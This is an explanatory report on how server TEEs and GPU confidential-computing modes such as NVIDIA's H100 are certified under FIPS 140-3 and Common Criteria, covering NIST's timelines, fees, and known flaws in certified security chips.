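Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture also protects whole virtual machines, but Arm licenses it to other companies as a design. A certificate applies to a named version of a product, so each chipmaker would have to get its own processor certified, with its own firmware, even if it followed Arm's design exactly.

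Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has had a module called "Alibaba Cloud Crypto" waiting for NIST's review since 22 November 2026. The name suggests general cryptography, and nothing in the entry connects it with a TEE. Huawei's iTrustee was certified against GlobalPlatform's phone profile, but the certificate has expired.

The absence of Chinese server processors from NIST's lists is weak evidence about their security. China runs its own certification of commercial cryptography, and a US validation does little for a vendor that sells mainly to Chinese buyers. Still, two Beijing companies, Infosec and JN TASS, have hardware security modules under test for US validation.

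### Why are Common Criteria certificates for server TEEs so rare?

Common Criteria could have covered isolation, which FIPS 140-3 could not, but vendors have explained very little about why they don't use Common Criteria. When a user on Intel's support forum asked whether Intel was trying to get SGX certified under either scheme, someone replied that "FIPS and the like" certify algorithms and hardware components but not TEEs. A forum reply is poor evidence of Intel's policy, and this one is right about FIPS 140 but wrong about Common Criteria, under which France and the Netherlands have certified TEEs for phones.

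A more convincing reason is that no protection profile exists for secure remote execution, as ANSSI noted. Without one, vendors cannot get certified through NIAP in the United States. In Europe this is more of an inconvenience, because a vendor can write its own security target, as NVIDIA did for its car hypervisor, but customers could not easily compare the result with a competitor's. The first vendor to try would also have to state publicly which attackers its TEE does not resist.

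Frequent firmware changes are a problem too, because a certificate names one version. Intel's TDX relies on the TDX Module, software that runs in a special processor mode alongside the hypervisor. In a security advisory, Intel told users of several Xeon generations to replace any TDX Module older than version 1.5.13, or 2.0.8 on some newer chips. If a laboratory had certified version 1.5.12, customers would have had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version that no laboratory had examined. Intel also warned that attestation responses would change after the update, so customers who kept the certified version might have found that their own attestation checks rejected it.

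This has happened more than once. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists what every supported processor with SGX or TDX needs to recover from each disclosed flaw. AMD likewise fixed the "UMC seed" problem with new firmware.

But phones need security updates too, and their TEEs do get certified. GlobalPlatform has shorter procedures for changed products, and laboratories can re-evaluate a product under Common Criteria. Firmware changes therefore explain why a server certificate would lose value quickly, but they don't fully explain why, as far as ANSSI could find, no vendor had obtained even one. AMD's FIPS modules show one way to avoid the problem, whether or not AMD intended it. The module boundary encloses a small library and leaves out the firmware that manages virtual machines, so AMD can presumably update that firmware without changing the validated module.

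That approach would work less well for evaluating isolation, so the size of the chip is a more serious obstacle there. A laboratory can test an encryption engine without looking at the rest of the processor, but isolation depends on the processor cores, the memory controllers, the firmware and the connections between them. A weakness in any of these could expose a customer's data. In 2013, the designers of GlobalPlatform's scheme already considered a phone's main processor too complex for the higher assurance levels.

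A review by Intel and Google gives some idea of the work involved in evaluating TDX. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes how engineers from the two companies spent five months of 2025 looking for flaws in version 1.5 of the TDX Module. They concentrated on two features, one of which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The review covered only this software component, and Intel's own researchers took part. An evaluation of TDX as a whole would also have to cover the processor. A vendor could ask for a low level such as EAL2, but a certificate of resistance only to a Basic attacker would hardly reassure someone who distrusts a cloud provider.

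The last proposed reason is that buyers don't ask for certificates. Roar's question is slight evidence against this, since Roar asked because customers "would value such validation". But customers can value a certificate and still buy without one. US federal agencies have to use validated cryptography, and AMD has gone through validation repeatedly, even for PC chips. If a large group of buyers made the same demand about isolation, vendors would have a much stronger reason to pay for an evaluation and help write a profile. Of the four reasons, this one and the missing profile seem to matter most. Each makes the other worse, because buyers can't easily demand conformance to a profile that doesn't exist, and vendors have little reason to write one without that demand.

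The largest buyers may also feel less need for a certificate because they can examine the technology themselves. In the 84-page report on the joint review, Google says the work uncovered several new vulnerabilities and bugs. A hospital can read the report for free and will learn more about the TDX Module from it than from any FIPS certificate. But the report is not an independent laboratory's assessment. Intel makes TDX, Google rents out servers that use it, and no certification body checked whether their review was thorough enough.

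## Does any certificate cover a GPU's confidential computing mode?

No known certificate covers a GPU's confidential computing mode as a whole. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, holds FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446 at Level 2. A FIPS validation can cover the mode's encryption and signatures, but not the barriers that keep a cloud provider's software out of the GPU's memory.

The level and number come from *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an undated notice from Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation. The number, 5446, falls between those of AWS's Nitro module (5310, June 2026) and the Go module (5581, November 2026). If NIST issued certificates at a steady rate, the H100 certificate dates from about late August.

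Corsec does not give the cryptographic boundary, the boards and firmware tested, the approved services, the caveats or the security level in each area. Buyers can look these up through NIST's *Validated Modules* page.

The notice mentions "built-in NVIDIA confidential computing" only in a general description of the H100. The same sentence also lists the switches that connect GPUs and a feature that divides one GPU among several users. It describes what NVIDIA sells and doesn't show that the laboratory tested these features.

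The H100 module must meet at least Level 2 in every applicable area, one level above AMD's server modules overall, so tampering has to leave visible evidence. That evidence is useful to the cloud provider's staff, who can inspect the card, but not to a hospital that rents the GPU and can't. Like AMD's validations, this one probably doesn't cover side-channel attacks.

### Which parts of the mode are cryptographic?

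According to NVIDIA, confidential computing mode starts with a "secure and measured boot", in which the GPU checks that its firmware is genuine and records hashes of what it loads. The GPU then opens a session with its driver, which runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, over SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to identify themselves and agree on keys. The GPU also signs an attestation report containing the recorded hashes.

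The customer's software checks that report before it sends any data. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, an independent explainer, the software also checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the GPU's certificates. The processor and the GPU can then exchange data encrypted with AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the data.

All these steps use cryptography, but the H100 does not encrypt its memory. Its memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, where they are harder to tap than a server's removable memory modules. The GPU decrypts incoming data and holds the patient records and the AI model unencrypted while it works on them.

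Access control protects the data at that point. When the mode is on, the GPU blocks the host machine from the protected memory and nearly all of the GPU's control registers. According to the explainer, about a thousand registers stay open for jobs such as power management and resets. A read of any other address returns zero, so the host can't distinguish a blocked register from an empty address.

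The GPU also has to block less direct routes to its data. NVIDIA's operations guide explains that firewalls stop developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which records what a GPU is doing. Programs also can't pass memory handles, which give access to a region of GPU memory, outside the trusted area.

| Function | Type | Can FIPS 140-3 cover it? | Does certificate 5446 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
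| Checking firmware at start-up | Cryptography | Yes | Almost certainly, for the module's own firmware |
| Agreeing keys with the driver | Cryptography | Yes, though often not the whole protocol | Not stated by Corsec |
| Encrypting the link to the processor | Cryptography | Yes | Not stated by Corsec |
| Signing the attestation report | Cryptography | The signature and key, but not whether the report is complete | Not stated by Corsec |
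| Blocking the host from GPU memory | Access control | No | No |
| Blocking registers and developer tools | Access control | No | No |
| Protecting eight GPUs and their switches together | Mostly access control | Only the cryptographic parts | Almost certainly not as a whole |

FIPS 140-3 tests access control, but that control mainly protects the module's own keys and other secrets, not a customer's AI model in GPU memory.

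### How much of the H100 is inside the boundary?

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, a copy of NIST's in-process list from before the validation, lists NVIDIA's module as "H100 Tensor Core GPU", the name of the whole product. That suggests the module has a wide boundary but does not prove it. AMD's Genoa certificate, for example, covers only a single signature check.

The H100 has several internal processors that handle security or management, and NVIDIA has published little about how they divide the work. If the certificate's boundary encloses the whole GPU, it includes the engines that encrypt traffic to and from the CPU. If it encloses only a security processor, those engines may be outside it, in which case the certificate would give no assurance about the encrypted link.

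A similar question is whether a validated module holds the attestation key and signs with it. If so, the laboratory would have checked how the module stores the key and who can use it. But buyers shouldn't assume this, just as they shouldn't for AMD's Turin module.

An independent description of the boundary would be especially valuable for this product. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* points out that customers can turn the mode on without changing their AI applications, but that the proprietary system underneath is complex and hard for researchers to study. A laboratory working for NVIDIA could see design documents that researchers can't.

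### Protected PCIe

Large AI models often need more than one GPU, but in the basic confidential mode on Hopper, a virtual machine can have only one. According to NVIDIA's announcement, a second mode called protected PCIe gives a single confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in an H100 or H200 server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left NVLink, the connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance.

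Those links therefore have no encryption for a laboratory to test. Their security depends on the switches sending data only where they should, and on nobody tapping the connections inside the server. The switches are separate chips with their own configuration, which NVIDIA includes in this mode's attestation. Since Corsec names only the GPU, the switches are almost certainly outside the validated module.

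Certificate 5446 might cover the encryption between the processor and each GPU, if the security policy includes it. But if the hospital's model needs all eight GPUs, most of the traffic while it runs may be between GPUs, where NVIDIA relies on isolation that no FIPS laboratory has tested.

### Does the validated firmware support the confidential mode?

NVIDIA sets minimum firmware versions for confidential computing, so a customer who also wants the FIPS validation needs a version that meets the minimum and is covered by the validation. For the single-GPU mode, NVIDIA's release notes for its 580-series software list a minimum of version 1.8.0 (also numbered 96.00.D9.00.XX) for the H100 and H200, 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800, and 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20.

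The announcement of protected PCIe set a lower minimum firmware version, 1.7.0. Corsec does not give the validated firmware version, so buyers need to find it in the security policy and compare it with the required minimum.

The dates give some reason to expect a mismatch. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* dates the H100's entry on NIST's testing list to 22 February 2024. In the 580-series release notes, NVIDIA calls for a tool dated April 2025, more than a year later. NVIDIA may have given the laboratory newer firmware during testing, but if the certificate names a version older than 1.8.0, customers can't both follow the release notes and stay on validated firmware. A smaller complication is that the H100's minimum ends in "XX", meaning NVIDIA accepts any ending, while a certificate normally gives the exact version.

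The security of a GPU's confidential mode can depend heavily on the version. In the release notes for the first general release of Hopper's confidential mode, NVIDIA warned that the mode could not yet replace encryption keys during use. Someone with physical access or full administrator rights could collect encrypted traffic and try to break the encryption or the key. NVIDIA advised customers to decide how much use of one key they could accept, and to restart the virtual machine when they needed new keys.

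The same release could also run out of initialisation vectors (IVs), the values that AES-GCM combines with the key for each encryption. Using the same IV twice with one key can expose data and let an attacker forge messages. When its IVs ran out, NVIDIA's system safely stopped transferring data rather than reuse one, although this crashed the application.

These IVs were 96 bits long. A 96-bit counter would take trillions of years to run out, even at a billion transfers a second, so presumably part of each IV was fixed and only the rest counted upwards. A 32-bit counter, for example, would run out after about 4.3 billion transfers, which would take about 12 hours at 100,000 transfers a second.

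NIST's algorithm tests would not reveal the missing key replacement, because they check whether AES-GCM gives correct outputs, which doesn't depend on the key's age. A full module validation also examines how the module forms its IVs. So if the policy for certificate 5446 lists the link's encryption as an approved service, it should include more detail about key replacement than any algorithm certificate could.

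### Blackwell, Rubin and the Vera module

Corsec's notice covers only the H100. A Blackwell or Rubin GPU is different hardware with different firmware, so it would need to appear on this certificate or have its own. NIST displayed 173 modules on its *Modules In Process List* of 26 November 2026 and hid eight. On its list of modules under test on 6 December, it displayed 225 and hid one. None of the displayed modules was NVIDIA's.

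FIPS 140-3 could cover more of Blackwell's confidential mode than of Hopper's, because Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs. A laboratory could test that encryption and how the GPUs agree on keys. For now, there is less public evidence of independent testing for Blackwell than for the older Hopper H100.

NVIDIA has submitted a module for its next generation of hardware, the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". Vera is NVIDIA's own server processor, designed to work with Rubin GPUs. According to sec-certs, the module joined NIST's in-process list on 21 August 2026. NIST began reviewing it on 16 September and was still reviewing it on 6 November.

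NVIDIA's module was missing from the displayed entries by 26 November, and again on 30 November. NIST may have validated it, but that would have been quick, because a module normally goes through comments and a final stage after the review. NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of the hidden entries. Its disappearance is not evidence of a certificate, but a buyer can check for one by looking up the module by name in NIST's database of validated modules.

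PSC probably stands for "platform security controller", NVIDIA's name for a security processor in some of its other chips. If so, the module is, like AMD's, a small controller that does cryptography for a much larger processor. A certificate for it would not cover the Rubin GPU. It might cover the signatures and keys that Vera uses to prove its identity, but would not cover whether Vera keeps a virtual machine's memory secret from the hypervisor.

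### AMD, Google and AWS accelerators

AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium chips, which compete with NVIDIA's GPUs for AI work, don't appear by name on either list. The lists leave out modules that have already been validated, and NIST counts more than 1,000 of those with active certificates. A module inside one of these accelerators could also have a name that doesn't mention the product.

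AMD's Versal ACAP, a different kind of accelerator with circuits that customers can partly reprogram, has been on the testing list since 19 August 2025. A certificate for Versal would not cover Instinct, which is a separate product.

Google has five modules under test, all listed on 25 February 2026. They include a random number generator, two encryption engines and a module that protects data on its way to storage. Several share names with Intel modules, so they seem more likely to belong to networking and storage hardware than to a TPU. Google also has three other entries on the in-process list, including one called "River Cryptographic Module". These are harder to identify, and their names don't connect them with a TPU either.

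AWS's entries are for its key management service, its Linux software and its Nitro cards. Trainium servers use Nitro cards, so validated encryption may protect some of the data that enters and leaves them. None of the entries covers the Trainium accelerator itself or any barrier between its memory and AWS's staff.

### NVIDIA's Common Criteria certificate for cars

NVIDIA has had isolation evaluated in a different product, its hypervisor for cars, DRIVE OS Virtualization Software. The hypervisor holds a Dutch Common Criteria certificate, which sec-certs records as NSCIB-CC-2500006-01-CR. Evaluators looked for ways to break the separation between virtual machines, at vulnerability analysis level AVA_VAN.3. No FIPS laboratory tests the H100's memory barriers in this way.

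NVIDIA presumably paid for this evaluation because carmakers wanted it. The company knows how to take a product through Common Criteria and was willing to write its own security target without a protection profile. Inexperience and the lack of a profile are therefore less likely to explain why its GPUs have no certificate. Low demand is a more likely explanation, although a GPU would also be harder to evaluate.

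The result for cars can't be applied to a data centre, because the hypervisor's role is different. In the car, the product under evaluation is the hypervisor, which controls the virtual machines, whereas on a rented GPU server the hypervisor belongs to the cloud provider and is treated as a potential attacker. A security target for the H100 would have to put the hypervisor outside the TOE and claim that the GPU protects data from it.

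The TOE would need to include the GPU's firmware, the engines that encrypt its traffic and the circuits that block the host. For protected PCIe, it would also need to include the four switches. Evaluators could then attack parts of the mode that FIPS does not cover, for instance by sending malformed commands through the thousand or so registers that stay open to the host. They could also try to extract the attestation key and score the attack.

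NVIDIA would also have to avoid assuming that the data centre is guarded and its staff are trustworthy. Otherwise, evaluators could disregard an attack in which a technician taps the unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs.

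## How long does certification take, and what does it cost?

NVIDIA's H100 took 29 to 30 months to get its FIPS 140-3 certificate, measured from its date on NIST's list of modules under test. Nearly 19 of those months, and perhaps more, passed before NIST had anything to review. NIST's queue has since become much shorter, so the laboratory stage is now probably the longest part of most validations. NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module. Laboratory fees and the vendor's staff time almost certainly cost more, but those amounts are harder to determine.

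### Who has the file at each stage

Before testing starts, the vendor defines the cryptographic boundary and writes the documents the laboratory will need. The algorithms and the source of randomness must also pass validation under their own NIST programmes. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) notes that NIST's demonstration server for algorithm tests is free. A vendor can use it to find mistakes before an accredited laboratory runs the official tests.

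The file then passes through up to eight stages, which NIST defines as follows. The last column shows the number of modules NIST displayed at each stage at the end of November 2026.

| Stage | Who has the file | What happens | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under test | Laboratory | The laboratory tests the module and writes its report | 225 |
| Cost recovery | NIST's billing office and the laboratory | NIST collects its fee | 3 |
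| Pending resubmission | Laboratory | The laboratory corrects problems from the CMVP's quick first check | 13 |
| Pending review | CMVP | The submission waits until reviewers have time | 13 |
| Review | CMVP | Reviewers read the submission and combine their comments | 69 |
| Comment resolution (lab) | Laboratory | The laboratory answers, with more tests or documents if necessary | 52 |
| Comment resolution (CMVP) | CMVP | Reviewers check the answers | 19 |
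| Finalization | CMVP and laboratory | Both make a last check, and the CMVP issues the certificate | 3 |

A submission skips the resubmission stage if the first check finds no problems. If the last check finds a problem, the submission goes back to comment resolution.

Part of the wait after testing is for the laboratory rather than NIST. Laboratories had 65 of the 172 modules that NIST listed as in process on 30 November. One of those modules, for a family of Cisco routers, had been with its laboratory since 29 January.

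### Where the H100's 29 months went

sec-certs keeps dated copies of NIST's lists, which make it possible to follow the H100 through the process. The testing list gives its date as 22 February 2024, and the GPU was still there on sec-certs' copy of 20 August 2025. It also appears on a later sec-certs copy that can't be older than mid-September, because that copy includes a module added on 16 September.

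NIST had the H100's file by 9 February 2026, but the H100 was still waiting for review on 11 July, according to sec-certs' copies of NIST's review list. Later copies show that the review had started by 24 July and that the H100 had left the list by 25 August. Corsec's announcement of certificate 5446 gives no date, but NIST almost certainly issued it between 24 July and 25 August.

| Part of the process | Time for the H100 |
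|---|---|
| Laboratory stage | Nearly 19 to 24 months |
| Fee, first check and waiting for review | 5 to 10 months |
| Review, comments and last check | About six weeks at most |

The laboratory probably spent only part of the 19 months testing. It may also have waited for NVIDIA to fix a problem found in testing, rewrite a document or supply new firmware, but outsiders can't tell for how long. The 29 months don't include any preparation NVIDIA did before February 2024.

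### NIST's queue is much shorter than it was

| Date in 2026 | Modules in process | Modules waiting for review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 281 | About 150 |
| 11 July | 270 | At least 57 |
| 25 August | 195 | 9 |
| 30 November | 181 | 13 |

The list grew until it reached 315 modules on 5 June, according to sec-certs, and then lost 120 in less than 12 weeks.

Of the 13 modules waiting at the end of November, eight had reached that stage during the month and one in late October. The other four are solid-state drives from SK hynix that had been waiting since 2025, one of them since August. NIST doesn't explain why. The laboratory may not have paid the fee, which is required before reviewers can start, or NIST may have put the modules on hold.

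The history of individual modules shows the same change:

| Module | First recorded on NIST's in-process list | Time until review began |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix network sensors | 30 November 2024 | 315 days |
| AWS Nitro card | 24 May 2025 | 329 days |
| Intel network card | 7 June 2025 | 250 days |
| NVIDIA Vera PSC | 21 August 2026 | 26 days |

These figures come from sec-certs' pages for Trellix, AWS, Intel and NVIDIA. AWS's module spent 377 days on the list. It waited 329 days for review to start, the review took 25 days, and the comments took another 23.

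Vera's 26 days cover only part of its validation. The laboratory had finished its work by then, and NIST was still reviewing the module on 6 November, 51 days after the review started and already twice as long as the review of AWS's module. This isn't unusual, since about 20 of the 69 modules in review at the end of November had been there for two months or more. Modules may now spend in review some of the time they used to spend in the queue.

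A radio from Silvus Technologies gives a better idea of how long the whole NIST part can take. It was not among the displayed entries on 11 July, was in the queue by 24 July, and reached the final stage on 25 November. The process therefore took at most about four and a half months, unless NIST had hidden an earlier entry.

None of the four modules in the table waited even one year for its review at NIST, though people still quote a two-year wait. Three of the four joined the list before the queue shrank. CIQ's documentation still gives "at least 12 months" as typical for NIST's part of the process, which was about right for AWS's module but looks too long for a well-prepared submission made now.

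The laboratory stage hasn't shown a similar improvement. About 100 of the 225 modules that NIST listed as under test on 28 November had been on the list for more than a year, and the oldest entries date from March 2024. Listing is voluntary, so some entries may be out of date. IBM's FlashCore Module 4, for example, appears as both under test and in review. Even so, a vendor that allows time only for NIST's queue is likely to miss its target date for certification.

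### What shortened the queue?

NIST is issuing certificates faster. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) for November ends with number 5098, and the February edition (2026) ends with number 5164, dated 20 February, a rate of about 24 certificates a month. Between AWS's certificate in early June and the Go module's in mid-November, the rate was about 50 a month. These figures somewhat overstate the work, because some certificates go to companies that put their own name on an existing module. Several of the February certificates, for example, are for modules "based on the OpenSSL FIPS Provider".

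It is less clear how NIST managed this. Lawlor put the CMVP's staff at about 15 people in October 2025, which isn't many for a list of almost 300 modules. NIST has tried several remedies:

- In 2024 it began to issue interim validations, which skip the full review. These cleared some old submissions, but the certificates are short-lived, so some of the work comes back later.
- The quick first check sends a poor submission back to the laboratory before a reviewer has spent days on it. "Pending resubmission" became a visible stage on NIST's list in 2026, after a change of stage names in March.
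- The Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Project (ACMVP) is developing tools that let laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form, so that software can check some of it. NIST described the work in a 2024 status report, CSWP 37.

The interim validations can't on their own explain what happened in the summer of 2026, since the list peaked about two years after they began. The first check fits the timing better. NIST also had a deadline, because FIPS 140-2 certificates stopped counting for new systems in September and vendors needed replacements. Automation may have helped, but the lists don't separate its effect from the others.

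Reviewers may also be reading submissions less closely than they used to. The H100's review, comments and final check took six weeks at most, which could mean that the review was lighter or that the submission was well prepared. A buyer can't tell which from the certificate unless it carries the caveat for an interim validation.

### What NIST charges

NIST (2026) publishes its fees. The extra fee applies when a review takes longer because the module is complex or the submission is poor.

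| Submission | Fee | Extra fee |
|---|---|---|
| New module, Level 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| New module, Level 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| New entropy source | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Larger update to a validated module | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Most smaller changes | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Simplest changes | None | $1,000 |

NIST's fee for the H100, a Level 2 module, was probably $17,000, since the rates were the same in 2025 and 2026. If NVIDIA also submitted a new entropy source, the total would have been $22,500, or $28,000 with both extra fees.

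NIST's fee for Level 4 is only $3,000 more than for Level 1, although the physical requirements are far stricter, because NIST charges for the time it spends reading the test report, while the laboratory does the drilling, heating and freezing. The fees have risen quickly. The fee for a new Level 1 module has doubled since October 2019, when it was $8,000.

### Laboratory bills and staff time

Vendors negotiate laboratory prices in private contracts, so there is no table of them like NIST's. Industry sources quote totals of more than $200,000 for a full validation, but these are hard to check without a breakdown, and many come from companies that sell a way to avoid the expense. If such a total is roughly right, NIST's fees are only about a tenth of it.

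Time estimates need the same caution. An article on Keyfactor's website puts a traditional validation at 18 to 30 months from start to certificate. Keyfactor sells security software, so it benefits when customers buy rather than build. The estimate is still reasonable, and the H100 falls at the upper end of the range. But the range covers the whole process, including the laboratory stage, so it doesn't support the claim of a two-year queue at NIST.

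The cost depends partly on the number of versions tested, because a laboratory must test the module on every processor model or operating system that the vendor wants the certificate to list as tested. It is much cheaper for the vendor to affirm that the module works on another platform, as AWS did for four of its Nitro chips, since NIST charges no standard fee to add one.

Documentation is another large cost. The vendor has to supply evidence for each assertion in the test standard, and engineers who know the design usually have to write it. A chip company may find that nobody ever wrote down how an old block of circuitry handles its keys. Weak documents add costs later through more comments, more laboratory hours and possibly NIST's extra fee. Consultancies such as Corsec sell help with the documentation.

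A failed test can be the most expensive problem. If the fault is in software, the vendor corrects it and the laboratory repeats the affected tests, but a fault in the circuits may force the vendor to narrow the boundary, give up a claim or wait for the next version of the chip.

Staff time is easy to underestimate because it isn't invoiced. If two engineers each cost the company $200,000 a year and spend half their time on a 19-month validation, their time costs about $317,000. That is 14 times the $22,500 that NIST would charge for a Level 2 module and its entropy source. The salaries are invented, but staff time would cost more than NIST's fees even at a quarter of this total.

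### Common Criteria and GlobalPlatform

Common Criteria evaluations at a given assurance level have no standard price, because the cost also depends on the size of the product. An EAL4 evaluation of a small device could easily cost less than an EAL2 evaluation of a whole operating system. The US Government Accountability Office collected cost ranges for EAL2 to EAL4 in 2006, but they are too old to help vendors much today.

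For the same product, though, a higher level always means more work. The biggest step for many vendors is probably from EAL3 to EAL4, where they must also supply source code and a modular design description. Few engineers know how to write the formal model that EAL6 requires. Assuming a stronger attacker also raises the cost, because evaluators who consider a High attack potential need rarer skills and better equipment than those who stop at Basic. A server TEE that claimed to resist a cloud provider's technicians would need the more expensive evaluation.

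NVIDIA's hypervisor for cars received its EAL4 certificate about 18 months after the first entry in its security target. The H100 took much longer, but the two aren't directly comparable. NVIDIA may have begun preparing the hypervisor for certification before it started the security target, and software is easier to correct than a chip.

A GlobalPlatform certificate should cost less than a national one against the same protection profile because it requires less paperwork. Reusing the results for an already certified chip lowers the cost further. The laboratory and the vendor agree on the laboratory's price between themselves.

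The laboratory that evaluated the Xuantie product used a version of the attack catalogue that GlobalPlatform had replaced by October 2023, six months before it issued the certificate. If laboratories use the newest catalogue when they begin, this evaluation took at least six months.

### Can certification keep up with AI chips?

NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022. When it announced the H100's successor, Blackwell, in March 2024, the H100 had been on NIST's testing list for less than a month. The H100 received its certificate more than four years after it was announced. By then, NVIDIA was offering confidential computing on Blackwell and had added Rubin, the next generation.

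A faster queue at NIST would have helped only a little. If the H100 had waited 26 days for its review, as Vera did, it would still have needed about two years from the date it appeared on the testing list. NVIDIA also let almost two years pass between the announcement and that date. It now aims to release new data-centre chips every year, so a two-year validation that starts at launch ends when the chip is two generations old.

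The certificate still has value at that point, because data centres keep their GPUs for several years and FIPS 140-3 certificates normally last for five. But a hospital that insists on a validated GPU has to rent the older model, even though Blackwell encrypts more of the traffic.

Vendors could start validation earlier. If it takes two years, they would need to begin before the final chip and firmware exist to have a certificate at launch, and every later change could require more testing. Starting early is more practical for a small security controller than for a whole GPU, especially if several generations use the same controller. NVIDIA may be taking this approach with Vera, whose module reached NIST in August 2026, the year the first Vera systems were due. A certificate for the module could arrive years earlier in the product's life than the H100's did, though it would cover much less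 of the machine.

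## What happens to a certificate when a flaw is found?

After someone finds a flaw in a certified product, the certificate still describes the version that the laboratory tested. It stays on the public list until it expires or the scheme updates, suspends or withdraws it. Meanwhile, the vendor usually ships a fix, which creates a new version that no laboratory has examined.

### Do certified products resist attack better?

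The best public evidence comes from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which looked up 5,356 Common Criteria certificates in the US National Vulnerability Database. This database gives each published flaw a CVE number and lists the products it affects. The researchers' software compared the vendor, name and version on each certificate with the product names in the database. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct.

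One study found at least one published vulnerability in 362 certified products, about 7% of the total. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the study's software could match only 684 certificates to a product name in the vulnerability database. Slightly more than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product is more likely to appear in the database if someone has reported a flaw in it.

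About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, and the other 41% were already public. Some of that 41% may be harmless, because the vendor could have patched the product before the evaluation, but the public documents don't show whether it did.

The researchers also used a rank correlation to test whether stricter requirements go with fewer or milder flaws. The correlation is −1 if a higher level always goes with fewer (or milder) flaws and 0 if there is no relationship.

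| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN, vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| ATE_COV, test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| ALC_CMC, version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| ALC_FLR, handling of flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL tended to have milder flaws, but not noticeably fewer. The correlation with severity is modest at −0.28, so the EAL accounts for roughly 8% (the square of −0.28) of the variation in how the products rank by severity.

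In this table, version control is associated with as much benefit as vulnerability analysis. But the requirements rise together from one EAL to the next, so the study can't separate their effects or show that the paperwork critics complain about is useful. Flaw handling, the "plus" in many certificates, shows no benefit. This is only weak evidence against it, because a vendor with good procedures for handling flaws probably publishes more of them.

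The study has other limits. It leaves out smart cards, which have most of the high-level certificates, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. It also counts flaws anywhere in the product, even outside the target of evaluation. For example, one certified network camera was evaluated on the assumption that its local network could be trusted. The study would count a flaw in the camera's network interface against it, even if the flaw didn't contradict the certificate.

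The study compares certified products with one another and has no matching group of uncertified ones. The researchers found that certified products have much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software, with buffer overflows the most common. The difference in severity may be due to better evaluation, or to vendors seeking high levels mainly for small, simple products.

### Three flaws in certified security chips

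The best-documented failures are in small security chips, which are much simpler than server processors and go through stricter evaluations. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in how Infineon's chips generated RSA keys. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues) reports recovering keys from an STMicroelectronics trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that guards a computer's keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a leak in Infineon's code for ECDSA signatures.

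| | ROCA (2017) | TPM-Fail (2019) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 |
| What the attacker gets | The private key behind a public key | A private signing key | A private signing key |
| Access needed | None, only the public key | Control of the computer that contains the chip | A few minutes with the opened device |
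| Cost or effort | $20,000 to $40,000 of computing for a 2048-bit key | About 80 minutes of signing | About €10,000 of equipment, then a day of computing |
| Inside the evaluated scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In each case the fault was in the cryptographic code, which these evaluations are meant to examine. Infineon's certificates even listed the version of the RSA library that contained ROCA.

The ROCA keys worked normally, so functional tests could not reveal the problem. Nemec and colleagues noticed it by studying the statistics of many keys exported from smart cards, without opening a chip or reading any code. An evaluator with the code might have noticed an unusual method of choosing prime numbers, but would have needed new mathematics to show that it was dangerous. Once that mathematics was public, anyone with a public key and some computing time could carry out the attack, as RSA's *ROCA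 Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) points out.

TPM-Fail is harder to excuse because the protection profile for TPMs explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks, which researchers had known about for more than 20 years. The attack relied on differences in how long the chip took to sign. Moghimi and colleagues don't establish why the laboratory missed it, but they conclude that evaluation methods need to evolve continuously because side-channel attacks improve so quickly.

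EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the version of the algorithm Infineon used, and other experts had considered it safe. Infineon's countermeasure was too weak. Roche's project took two years, with long pauses. On the general Common Criteria scale, more than six months' work by an expert already scores 25 points, just beyond what AVA_VAN.5 requires a product to resist. This doesn't fully excuse the evaluators, because they use a separate scale for smart cards and had access to source code that Roche lacked.

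A product can meet its requirements one year and fail them the next because an attacker no longer has to discover a weakness once it is published, so the attack scores far fewer points. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that by late 2024 someone had already asked the security firm NCC Group to duplicate EUCLEAK.

Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at a US laboratory, argues more generally in *SoK* that an evaluation has to stop, although the search for flaws is open-ended. Schemes limit the evaluation by time, public sources and the assumed attacker's strength, but real attackers ignore these limits. How deeply an evaluator looks also depends partly on skill and curiosity, and the vendor chooses the laboratory. One example is a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip through a small hole in the case, an attack that apparently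 no evaluator had thought of.

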